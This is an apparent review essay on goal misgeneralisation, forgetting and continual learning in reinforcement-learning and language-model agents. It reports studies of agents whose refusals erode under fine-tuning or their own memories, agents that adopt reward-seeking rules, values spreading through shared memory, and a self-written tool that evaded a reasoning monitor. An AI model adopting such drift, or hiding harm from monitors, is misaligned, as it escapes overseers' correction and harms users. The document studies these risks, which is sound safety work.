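Wołczyk and colleagues measured scores and success rates, so their results mainly concern skills. For the Sokoban puzzle, though, the score doesn't show whether the fine-tuned agent forgot how to solve it or stopped trying to. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward, and the agent turned to strategies that brought reward sooner.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured the loss of a restraint. Their agent crossed a frozen lake on a 4-by-4 grid, earning 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and had to avoid holes in the ice. After it had learned to cross one lake safely, the researchers fine-tuned it on a lake with holes in other places and then tested it on the first lake again:

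| Method | Hazardous squares where it chose a safe move | Runs without falling in | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

All three adapted agents crossed the new lake every time, so testing them only there would not have revealed the loss. Even a small loss can do a lot of damage. In the table, ordinary fine-tuning made the agent unsafe on only 12% of the hazardous squares, but the agent fell in on 90% of its runs.

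SafeAdapt prevents this loss with a mathematical guarantee:

1. List every state in which some action could be unsafe, and the safe actions in each.
2. Calculate a range for each parameter such that, as long as all parameters stay within their ranges, the agent's most likely action in every listed state is safe.
3. After each update, move any parameter that has left its range back to the edge.

The second step checks whether the probabilities of a state's n safe actions add up to more than n/(n + 1). If they do, the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75. If an unsafe action were the most likely, with probability p, each safe action could have a probability of at most p, so the three together could total at most 3p. They could also total at most 1 − p, and both limits can hold only if the total is 0.75 or less.

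The guarantee requires a finite set of states, a complete list of unsafe actions and an agent that always takes its most likely action. It also covers only the first lake. A similar guarantee would protect the search robot from the hazards of the mock buildings, to which it never returns, but not from a lift shaft in a new place. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that the permitted ranges might contain no policy that reaches the goal.

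*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, by the same researchers (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli), extends the idea from safe actions to old behaviour more generally. Their method, CertAlign, restricts updates to a region where every policy provably retains the behaviour from the original task. In tests on the frozen lake and a simulated moon landing, only CertAlign preserved this behaviour both provably and in practice, and the agent could still learn new tasks to some extent. "Alignment" here means agreement with the old behaviour, whether or not that behaviour served the right goal.

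None of these experiments tested whether adaptation changed an agent's goal. To find out, researchers would have to test the agent before and after it adapts, using levels where different goals lead to different behaviour.

### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed agents should keep learning if they still receive a reward signal and their environment is too complex to master in advance. Forgetting could be a reason to stop an agent from learning once it is in use, but the paper gives four reasons why an agent's situation may change after release: its own actions alter the environment, the environment changes by itself, people change what they want from the agent, and events occur that were absent from training.

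One example is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' responses every one and a half to two hours. This retraining reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the share that users accepted by 28%. Another example is the ride company Lyft's system for matching drivers to passengers, which learns from the outcomes of its matches and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

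Both systems make a huge number of decisions, get feedback quickly and can recover from a single mistake. The search robot has none of these advantages. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to deployments where a reward signal is still available, and a reward that arrives only when the casualty is found barely meets that condition.

Robots can adapt quickly when feedback is frequent, though. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target, then disabled one of its legs, made the floor slippery or moved the area in which targets appeared. The robot updated its network after every step, using only the latest experience. This raised its success rate by up to 90% compared with the original policy. In harder tasks with robot arms, recovery was more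 limited and performance declined over time.

These robots received a dense reward and practised over many episodes. They also observed the target's position, so moving the target tested their skills rather than whether they had learned the right goal. The researchers deliberately left forgetting out of the study, but it would be worth measuring because a robot that discards each experience after one update has no old examples to train on again.

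### Keeping a goal or repairing it

Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention methods can do harm if the original policy is flawed, because they stop the agent from improving. A proxy goal is such a flaw. The formulas for the three penalties imply that each would affect it differently, but this has not been tested.

Suppose the search robot has learned to go to the exit room, and new training could teach it to look for the casualty instead. Behavioural cloning would not penalise this change, because its stored states come from the mock buildings, where both goals require the same moves. But it wouldn't help the robot find the right goal either.

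Kickstarting would hinder the change. In the ruin, the old policy heads for the exit room, so kickstarting would penalise the robot at every junction where it became less likely to do the same. Because the reward stays at zero until the robot finds the casualty, this penalty could easily dominate what it learns. If the change involved parameters important for the old behaviour, elastic weight consolidation would hinder it too.

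Reinforcement learning may preserve a proxy goal even without a penalty. If it tends to find the successful policy closest to the original, the new training creates no pressure to remove a proxy that still works. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result about language models, in which reinforcement learning strengthens all the strategies that succeed in training, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the demonstrated ones. A method that forgets less could therefore be worse at removing a wrong goal.

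Adaptation can correct a goal if the agent meets situations where pursuing the proxy reduces its reward and gets enough feedback to learn this. Forgetting the proxy is not enough, because a robot that no longer went to the exit room might just wander about, and it could also lose its ability to climb stairs.

Ideally, the robot would keep its skills and change only its goal. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) describes a way to do something similar in small environments. Its algorithm keeps separate records of the reward and the effects of each action in each state. When the environment changes, the algorithm checks each record against new observations and discards old data only where the two conflict. A robot using it could keep what it knew about doors and stairs while giving up the belief that the exit room brings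 a reward.

The algorithm may need a lot of evidence before it discards old data. Suppose an environment has 100 states and 4 actions, 1% of the records may change between deployments, and each deployment provides 10,000 observations. Entering the exit room earned a reward of 1 on all 1,000 occasions in the previous deployment and now earns nothing. With 95% confidence and a memory of 100 deployments, the formulas require about 100 unrewarded entries before the algorithm discards the old data. This is mainly because the algorithm allows for random rewards. If rewards were known not to be random, one unrewarded entry would be enough, but the robot would still need to store what it had learned about reward separately from its skills. In an ordinary neural network, both depend on the same parameters.

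## How much does asking for help protect, and what is left without it?

If the search robot had a working radio, it could ask the team one question from the exit room and learn that nobody is there and that it should look elsewhere. A hundred unrewarded visits might not teach it that. The difference in performance between an agent that can ask for help and one that can't is therefore a rough measure of how much an agent loses by working unsupervised. It depends on whether the agent asks at the right moment, and an agent with a wrong goal often doesn't.

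### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests this with an agent that learned to run past misplaced coins. The researchers trained a second agent on levels with randomly placed coins to act as the expert. The first agent played 1,000 such levels, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

Five of the rules for when to ask were based on the agent's uncertainty about its next move, such as a low probability for its most probable move. To set the thresholds, the researchers recorded the same measures on ordinary training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile of those values made the agent ask on about 20% of its steps. There was no penalty for asking, but the researchers compared rules at equal rates of asking.

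All five rules improved on the agent playing alone, even when it asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. However, the agent made most of its requests after reaching the wall at the far right, and rarely asked when it met the coin on the way. The researchers suggest that it became uncertain because the level had not ended as usual. A search robot with such a rule would call for help from the exit room, which helps only if it can still get back to the casualty in time.

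Two other rules used Deep SVDD, a program that learns what normal observations look like and gives unusual ones a high score. It did barely better than the uncertainty rules when given the raw game image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels, but clearly better when given the agent's internal features.

Asking at random with a fixed probability at every step also clearly beat the uncertainty rules, and did about as well as the rules based on unusual observations. Because random requests come throughout the level, the expert can often step in before the agent has passed the coin. This result also weakens the evidence from the earlier comparison, since an expert that chooses a fifth of the moves will collect some extra coins whether or not the agent has detected anything unusual. An improvement over playing alone therefore doesn't show that a rule detects trouble.

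### Why the agent doesn't notice that the coin has moved

To find out how well a request rule could do, the researchers trained two request policies directly on the test levels with the expert present. A real team could not do this because it would not have the deployment environment in advance. Both policies did far better than all the other rules. They also beat the expert playing alone, so the first agent must sometimes have had the better move.

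The policy that received the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's own features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. The second policy had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay and the expert could guide the jump. This was a good strategy, but it did not depend on seeing a coin.

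The likely explanation is that the agent's features contain little or no information about the coin. Suppose the network turns an image x into features f(x), and these features stay the same when the coin is removed from the image. Any rule for requesting help that uses only f(x) must then give the same result with or without the coin. This includes rules based on uncertainty, because the network computes its move probabilities from those features. Moving the threshold changes how often the agent asks, but can't make it ask because of the coin.

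The network could earn the full reward in training without representing the coin separately from the end wall. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent responded to the coin to some extent. In a different agent, a maze-solving mouse, Mini and colleagues found channels that tracked the cheese even though the mouse often went to the corner instead. A rule for when that mouse should ask for help could at least use those channels.

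Even an agent that sees the coin may have no reason to ask for help. Its uncertainty is about which move to make, and if it has firmly learned to run right, a coin in the middle of the level may not make it less certain.

### Learned rules for handing over control

A larger test suggests that these difficulties also arise outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. The 19 test environments included grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several.

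The agents had no access to the expert while learning when to ask, so the researchers trained a deliberately weak agent on a limited number of tasks and had the fully trained agent act as the expert. They chose the request rule that worked best for this pair. This procedure generally picked good rules from those available. The main limitation was that the rules were too simple, since most just compared one score with a threshold. In 10 of the 19 environments, neural-network policies trained with access to the real expert and test tasks did substantially better. In 15 environments, raw observations were more useful to those policies than the agent's own features alone.

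This rehearsal probably wouldn't help with a wrong goal. If a half-trained search robot practised asking a fully trained one for help, both might be heading for the exit room, and the expert would confirm the error. The benchmark's version of CoinRun varies the difficulty of the levels, so its results mainly concern agents that lack skill.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead used records of earlier missions to teach robots when to alert a human supervisor. The robots learned to ask when an intervention was likely to be useful, given how well they were progressing alone. In simulation and in a study with real users, this made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts. It helped novice supervisors without hindering experts. But a robot that drives smoothly to the wrong room may appear to be progressing well. To learn to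 ask for help in that case, it would need records of a supervisor correcting that mistake.

Training can also improve language-model agents' judgement about when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes a reward for asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones. Models trained with it on database tasks also asked better questions on software engineering tasks, and vice versa. The researchers take this as evidence that knowing when to ask is a general skill. Their tasks test whether a model notices that it can't resolve an uncertainty alone, whereas the CoinRun agent was seldom uncertain until it reached the wall.

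### Small risks over many steps

These experiments count coins and rewards, which an agent can usually make up for later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that can't be repaired, which they call catastrophes. At each step t, the agent's action gives it a probability μₜ of avoiding catastrophe, provided that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through T steps is the product

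μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A robot that survives each step with probability 0.999 has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. It would need a probability of about 0.99999 per step to have a 99% chance. An average loss of 0.001 per decision would be a good result in Christiano's low-stakes setting, but here it means that the robot will probably be destroyed.

The agent can ask for help from a mentor, which is a human or system that shows what it would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as the number of steps, T, grows.

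No algorithm can guarantee safety in every environment if the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches 0. Its worst-case regret provably approaches 1, which means there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each has its own safe action, which the agent can't infer from the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. In a version of the construction where a mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, these small risks accumulate until the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

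The positive result needs further conditions:

- **Local generalisation.** An action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. More precisely, the difference in safety can be at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed number L.
- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that isn't too complex. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a good learner to make when predicting the mentor. A weaker limit on complexity is enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated.
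- **Answers on request.** The mentor must be available at every step. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so a careless mentor would make it worth little.

Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks for help both approach 0. The agent usually takes the action it predicts the mentor would take, and occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Before taking a predicted action, it compares the current situation with past ones in which this same check led it to ask and the mentor chose that action. If even the most similar one is too different, it asks the mentor.

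### One attempt in an irreversible environment

A rescue robot must do more than avoid catastrophe, since it may be able to do that by staying near the front door. The 2024 paper leaves open how an agent can also earn a high reward when it has only one attempt and some actions are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) solve a version of this problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

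In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent faces two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward. The agent can't tell which is which beforehand and can't switch after choosing. Without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result, but a single answer from a mentor solves the problem.

The theorem covers environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It defines lost reward as the total the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the agent's total, so reward lost by falling into Hell still counts even if the agent then does its best there. If local generalisation holds and the mentor is learnable, as before, a similar algorithm makes both the lost reward and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps.

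The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. One comes from the agent ending up in worse states than the mentor would have, and the other from the agent acting worse than the mentor would in the states it does reach. An algorithm that almost never makes an irreparable mistake keeps both parts small.

This agent learns only from the mentor's actions and does not use the reward, so a sparse reward doesn't hinder it. It also doesn't bring a wrong goal from earlier training. If the mentor wants to find the casualty, the agent gradually learns to act toward that goal.

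The cost is a large number of questions. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly like

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps the agent asks for help on about 3% of steps for n = 1, 32% for n = 5 and 53% for n = 10, where n is the number of values describing each input. A camera image contains thousands of values. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

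They also assume that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two states are. The CoinRun experiment shows how badly this assumption can fail. If the agent compares states by features that omit the coin, it can't distinguish a level with a coin in the middle from one without, so it has no reason to ask for help. Local generalisation also fails, because the right move differs between two states that the agent treats as identical.

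### Stopping

The search robot has no mentor in the ruin. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines what an agent can still do when its only options are to follow its existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its results change gradually as situations become less familiar.

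They prove that such an agent must sometimes hold back, because an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where the policy has turned out to be harmful. When situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its average loss per step, compared with the best choices, approaches 0.

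Caution fails when every situation is far from training. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 situations, all equally unfamiliar. In one possible world, its policy earns 1 every time, and in another it loses 999 every time. Trying the policy once loses 999 in the bad world, while never trying it forgoes 1,000 in the good one. No algorithm can guarantee a small average loss in both. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent can then only do nothing throughout, which for a robot at the entrance to a ruin unlike any mock building means staying outside.

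The method also isn't designed to detect a wrong goal. A robot that drives to the exit room and finds nobody earns 0, the same as if it had stood still, so it wouldn't learn from the reward to stop.

Language-model agents can also benefit from stopping. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions and risky tools. In one task, a user wanted to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. The researchers compared ordinary instructions with two that allowed the model to quit:

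| Instructions | Average change in safety (scale 0–3) | Average change in helpfulness (scale 0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| The model may quit if it wants to | +0.17 | −0.007 |
| The model must quit if it can't rule out harm or needs more information | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Models responded very differently to the stronger instructions. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Simply giving models the option to quit made less difference, which the researchers attribute to a "compulsion to act".

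The safety score covers only the risks of what an agent does with its tools. An agent that quits before doing anything risky gets full marks, even though one of the simulated tools is an emergency dispatch system, where people could die if the agent does nothing. Quitting also returns the task to the user, who can say which Bitcoin address is right, but if nobody receives the message, the task is just left undone.

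### Preferring actions that the agent can undo

A less drastic fallback is to keep moving but avoid anything irreversible. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognise when they couldn't get back to where they started, for example after dropping an object off a table. The agents learned to avoid these states, and asked for a reset if they predicted they were in one.

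Once the robot enters an irreversible state, the method gives it slightly less than the lowest normal reward at every step, forever. If the lowest normal reward is 0, the penalty is 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, getting stuck is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. Finding the casualty is worth at most 1, so the robot would avoid a shortcut with even a 10% chance of trapping it.

People need to label only some states as reversible or irreversible. Once a run reaches an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so a binary search can find the point of no return in a run of 100,000 steps with about 17 labels. In a simulated maze, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. On two tasks with simulated objects, agents needed only about 100 resets in 3 million steps.

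An alternative method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) needs no labels. It learns which of two states usually comes first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken and never the other way round, breaking it is probably irreversible. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, agents using this method needed considerably more resets, so the labels were useful.

The search robot could learn either way in the mock buildings, where resets are available, and carry what it learned into the ruin. It would recognise hazards like those it had already met, such as an open stairwell, but it might not recognise a floor that looks solid and is about to collapse. The classifier in the maze also marked many harmless places as irreversible. This did no damage because they weren't on the way to the goal, but in the ruin a place wrongly marked as irreversible might contain the casualty.

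Avoiding irreversible actions would keep it possible to correct a wrong goal, but wouldn't itself correct it. A robot that has gone to the wrong room by a route it can retrace may still find the casualty if something prompts it to leave. However, Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never has to enter an irreversible state. A rescue may require the robot to cut through a beam, and the robot can't recover the time it spends on a wrong route.

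### Pessimism about the unknown

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that is pessimistic about anything unprecedented. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. As it gains experience, it becomes confident that familiar behaviour won't lead to −L. It can't rule this out for new kinds of events, so trying something new means risking a large loss for little gain.

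When the agent's estimate of its future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, its estimate is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

For L = 999, this reaches −1 at p = 0.002, so a 0.2% chance of lasting disaster is enough for the agent to hand over control. A reward of 0 is near the top of the range from −999 to 1, so a long run of zeros wouldn't by itself trigger the handover.

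Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a new kind of event before a mentor has. This holds for any event that a sufficiently short program can detect, and each extra bit in the program doubles the L required. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the best mentor almost all the time.

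Unlike the CoinRun network, this agent considers every pattern a program could find in the agent's full history, including patterns that never mattered for reward. In principle, it could detect that a coin has moved. But no computer can run it exactly, and the known approximations are very slow.

It also treats good and bad surprises alike. The search robot has never reached a casualty away from an exit, so with a large L it would leave that first success to a mentor. It has never encountered an exit room without a casualty either, so pessimism gives it no reason to prefer the right goal to the wrong one. The theorem also depends on a mentor taking over. Ebtekar and Cohen state that an agent can't guarantee safety by itself in fully general environments. Without a mentor, the handover could at most serve as a signal to stop.

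### When no default is safe

All these fallbacks work best if the agent can safely wait. Stopping is a good default when the surroundings are stable and the delay does little harm, or when someone will soon arrive. A robot parked on solid ground outside the ruin meets the first condition, but one in a corridor that is filling with water doesn't.

There may be no safe default in the middle of a task. Suppose the robot is holding up a concrete slab above the casualty when its map stops matching what it sees. If it lets go, the slab falls. If it freezes, the slab falls when its battery runs out. If it tries to prop the slab up, it has to do something it never practised. Every option may end in an irreversible state, so a preference for reversible actions doesn't help it choose. Pessimism doesn't help either if disaster seems equally likely whatever the robot does. It would have to compare how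 the options affect the casualty, which requires the right goal.

The studies of stopping, reversibility and pessimism don't test agents in this position. Liaw and Plaut assume that doing nothing always earns 0, and Bonagiri and colleagues instruct a model to quit when no action seems safe. A search team could prepare by choosing a different default for each stage, such as backing out while the robot is still near the entrance and continuing to hold anything it has lifted. It could also forbid the robot to lift a slab unless it has enough battery to finish the job. The team would have to make these choices before sending the robot in, and could make them only for situations it can foresee.

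## Do language-model agents that learn after release face the same problem?

The search robot's team has to settle the robot's defaults in advance because nobody can reach it once it is inside. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools so it can read files, send emails or run code over many steps to finish a task. Unlike the robot's team, the company that runs such an agent can usually stop it, clear its memory or replace it with an earlier version. But an agent that keeps learning after release learns from situations that nobody selected for training, and the company may not notice that the agent's goal has changed until the agent has acted on the new one.

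### The four conditions compared

Language models can learn proxy goals much as game-playing agents do. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which harmful and harmless requests were written in different styles, and the models learned to judge requests by style instead of harmfulness. Safety testers may write formally, while ordinary users write casually and make typos. A model that relies on style could therefore refuse every harmful request in a test but comply when ordinary users make the same requests afterwards.

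Sparse rewards are also common in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives one reward if it is correct and another if it is not, even when the model has written pages of reasoning. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses the same kind of signal for safety, comparing the model's decision to refuse or answer with a label that marks the request as harmful or harmless. Rewards may be less sparse after release, because everyday use can provide much more frequent feedback, for example when a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

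Long tasks expose an agent to distribution shift, some of which it causes itself. Its earlier messages, files and mistakes become part of its later input, and after hundreds of steps this history may look unlike anything in its training. Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that learning after release makes distribution shift worse, partly because a system can change the data it later meets, and connects this to goal misgeneralisation.

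The remaining condition, a single attempt with no resets and nobody to step in, is only partly met. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described deployed models as frozen, meaning that their weights (the network's parameters) changed only in separate updates and each conversation started afresh. Clearing the context (the text the model is working from) is therefore a reset. Someone can also delete a harmful note that an agent has saved. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from the weights, but a developer who has kept an earlier copy of them can restore it, though the model then loses everything it has learned since.

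These resets restore the agent, but not its environment. Nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong person, and a developer can't roll back copies of a model other people have downloaded. People can often step in, but only if the agent asks or somebody is watching. The closest match to the robot's single attempt is one irreversible action in a job the agent otherwise does many times, so the argument that every action is a test applies here too.

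### Three ways that learning could change a goal

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that agents could acquire new goals in three ways after release. This is mostly a prediction about future systems, supported by analogies and a few early examples.

One way language-model agents could face the same problem is by learning from data that developers no longer control. Before release, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, an agent learns from whatever makes it successful at its job. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who work in sales often become better at manipulating others. The post suggests that agents could change in similar ways. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding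 obvious signs of AI use.

Agents might also revise their own values. The post borrows the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. For example, a person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring only about total welfare. An agent might begin this process when two of its goals conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, or when it meets a situation in which human preferences are unclear. Developers may encourage this. In the constitution for its Claude models, for instance, Anthropic expresses the hope that Claude will reflect on its values and endorse them.

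According to the post, other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way. An agent can question a subgoal, such as which file to edit first, without asking whether it should follow its instructions at all. If it does ask, its conclusions matter more if it has memory, because it can save them and act on them in every later task, while a model without memory loses them when the conversation ends. The new values could be better or worse than the old ones. Because the agent would have reached them by reasoning, they need not have matched the intended goal during training, as the robot's proxy did.

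Shared memory could then spread a goal from one copy of an agent to others. Several copies of a coding agent may already read the same file of instructions and notes, so a conclusion that one copy writes down can influence the rest. The post repeats an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. As a partial precedent, some chatbot personas convinced users to share prompts that would bring up the same persona elsewhere, though these personas depended on people to spread them.

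The severity of the problem depends on the form the learning takes. If an agent can change only a text file of limited size, people can read the file and delete it. If it can change its weights without limit, people may not be able to tell what it has learned. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents of the second kind to the public, but open-source versions will probably appear once the technology is widespread. One drawback of text files is that an agent can copy them more easily than weights.

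Learning after release could also help with alignment. Developers could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaved in a new situation, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. They could also monitor the agent's memories if these were readable, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. The post adds that methods which teach new skills efficiently may not teach good behaviour as well.

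### Testing an agent that keeps changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users to illustrate how a safety evaluation can become outdated. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to give in when people object. Its refusals then no longer match the results of the evaluation, even though nobody has attacked it.

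This is a familiar kind of proxy goal. Suppose 98% of the people who object are legitimate. An assistant that gives in to everyone who objects does the right thing in 98% of these conversations, and if the other 2% are also satisfied, their ratings won't correct it. The robot's reward, by contrast, would at least have been right in the buildings that distinguished the two goals.

Testing more often would help, but Chan points out that current evaluations are too expensive to run continuously. In one scenario from Chan's slides, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. A model can also learn from repeated tests, getting better at passing them without becoming safer. It is also hard to test in advance what an agent will be like after months of work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could write artificial memories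 of the right length, but would find it much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use.

Some proposals would require retesting a model once it has drifted past a set limit. Chan suggests checking properties that should hold whatever the model has learned. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed. Chan adds that nobody has yet applied such tests to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough by themselves.

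### Harmless training can weaken refusals

The best-established measurements are of fine-tuning, which usually happens in a separate stage, not during use. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations proposed since then. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, depend on a small part of the network, or be easy to undo because the model learned so much more from its original training data.

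Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples can be enough to make its safety collapse, while its general abilities decline only mildly. A few safety examples can restore its refusals. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still represents what is unsafe, but that fine-tuning has disrupted the pathway from this information to its answer. Training only a small set of added parameters reduced the early collapse, but this protection weakened with more fine-tuning.

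Reinforcement learning may damage a model's safety training less than learning from fixed answers does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards maintains safety guardrails, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting. Chan notes that large models also have more capacity and less interference. Neither point guarantees that a model will stay safe through thousands of small updates from its users.

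### Agents that rewrite their memories and tools

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memories, tools or working procedures. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with these summaries in its context:

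| Agent | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its own summaries | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With summaries, told to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The agent's weights never changed, so deleting the summaries would restore the original agent. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the effect came from what the agent had learned and how much from having a long text about coding in its context. Testing the agent with a summary of equal length by someone else would have helped separate the two.

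Updating the weights also reduced safety. Models that trained on problems they had set themselves became less safe on every benchmark in the comparison. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original score. A computer-use agent that had avoided phishing websites stopped avoiding them after training itself.

Another experiment comes closer to a change of goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short work histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each showing which actions had earned good feedback. They then gave each agent a new case in which repeating those actions would be wrong. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models made this mistake in more than 60% of cases, but never without the histories. Telling the agents to treat the histories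 only as references lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By the definitions used here, this failure is partly reward misspecification, because the customer did reward the refund. It also shows that an agent may need little evidence to adopt a new rule. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each stage, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

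*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) added a control that earlier work lacked by pairing each self-updating personal assistant with an otherwise identical one that could not update itself. Each of 48 sequences contained five tasks from which the agent could learn, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. Depending on the sequence, the agent could change its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. Across three models, the updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed agents failed none.

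That contrast is much sharper than one would expect in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly revised the tests to find ones that the updating agent failed and the fixed agent passed. Across all the candidate tests they tried, which is a fairer comparison, the updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%). The updating agent alone failed 514 candidates, and the fixed agent alone failed 242, so a failure by only the updating agent doesn't prove that an update caused it. These figures still come from a search for failures, so they don't estimate how often failures occur in practice.

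The failures resemble goal misgeneralisation in that habits useful in the learning tasks carried over to situations where they did harm. For example, an agent that had succeeded by combining details from different sources might start doing so in every task, and so disclose private information to an employer. However, the agents received feedback only on whether they had completed a task, not on whether they had done so safely. This feedback left out part of what the designers wanted, whereas the search robot's reward was correct. Updating did raise the share of test tasks the agents completed, from 35.7% to 47.2%.

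Someone can still intervene before such an agent acts. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning and stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those from changed tools. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, so the agent's reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked them.

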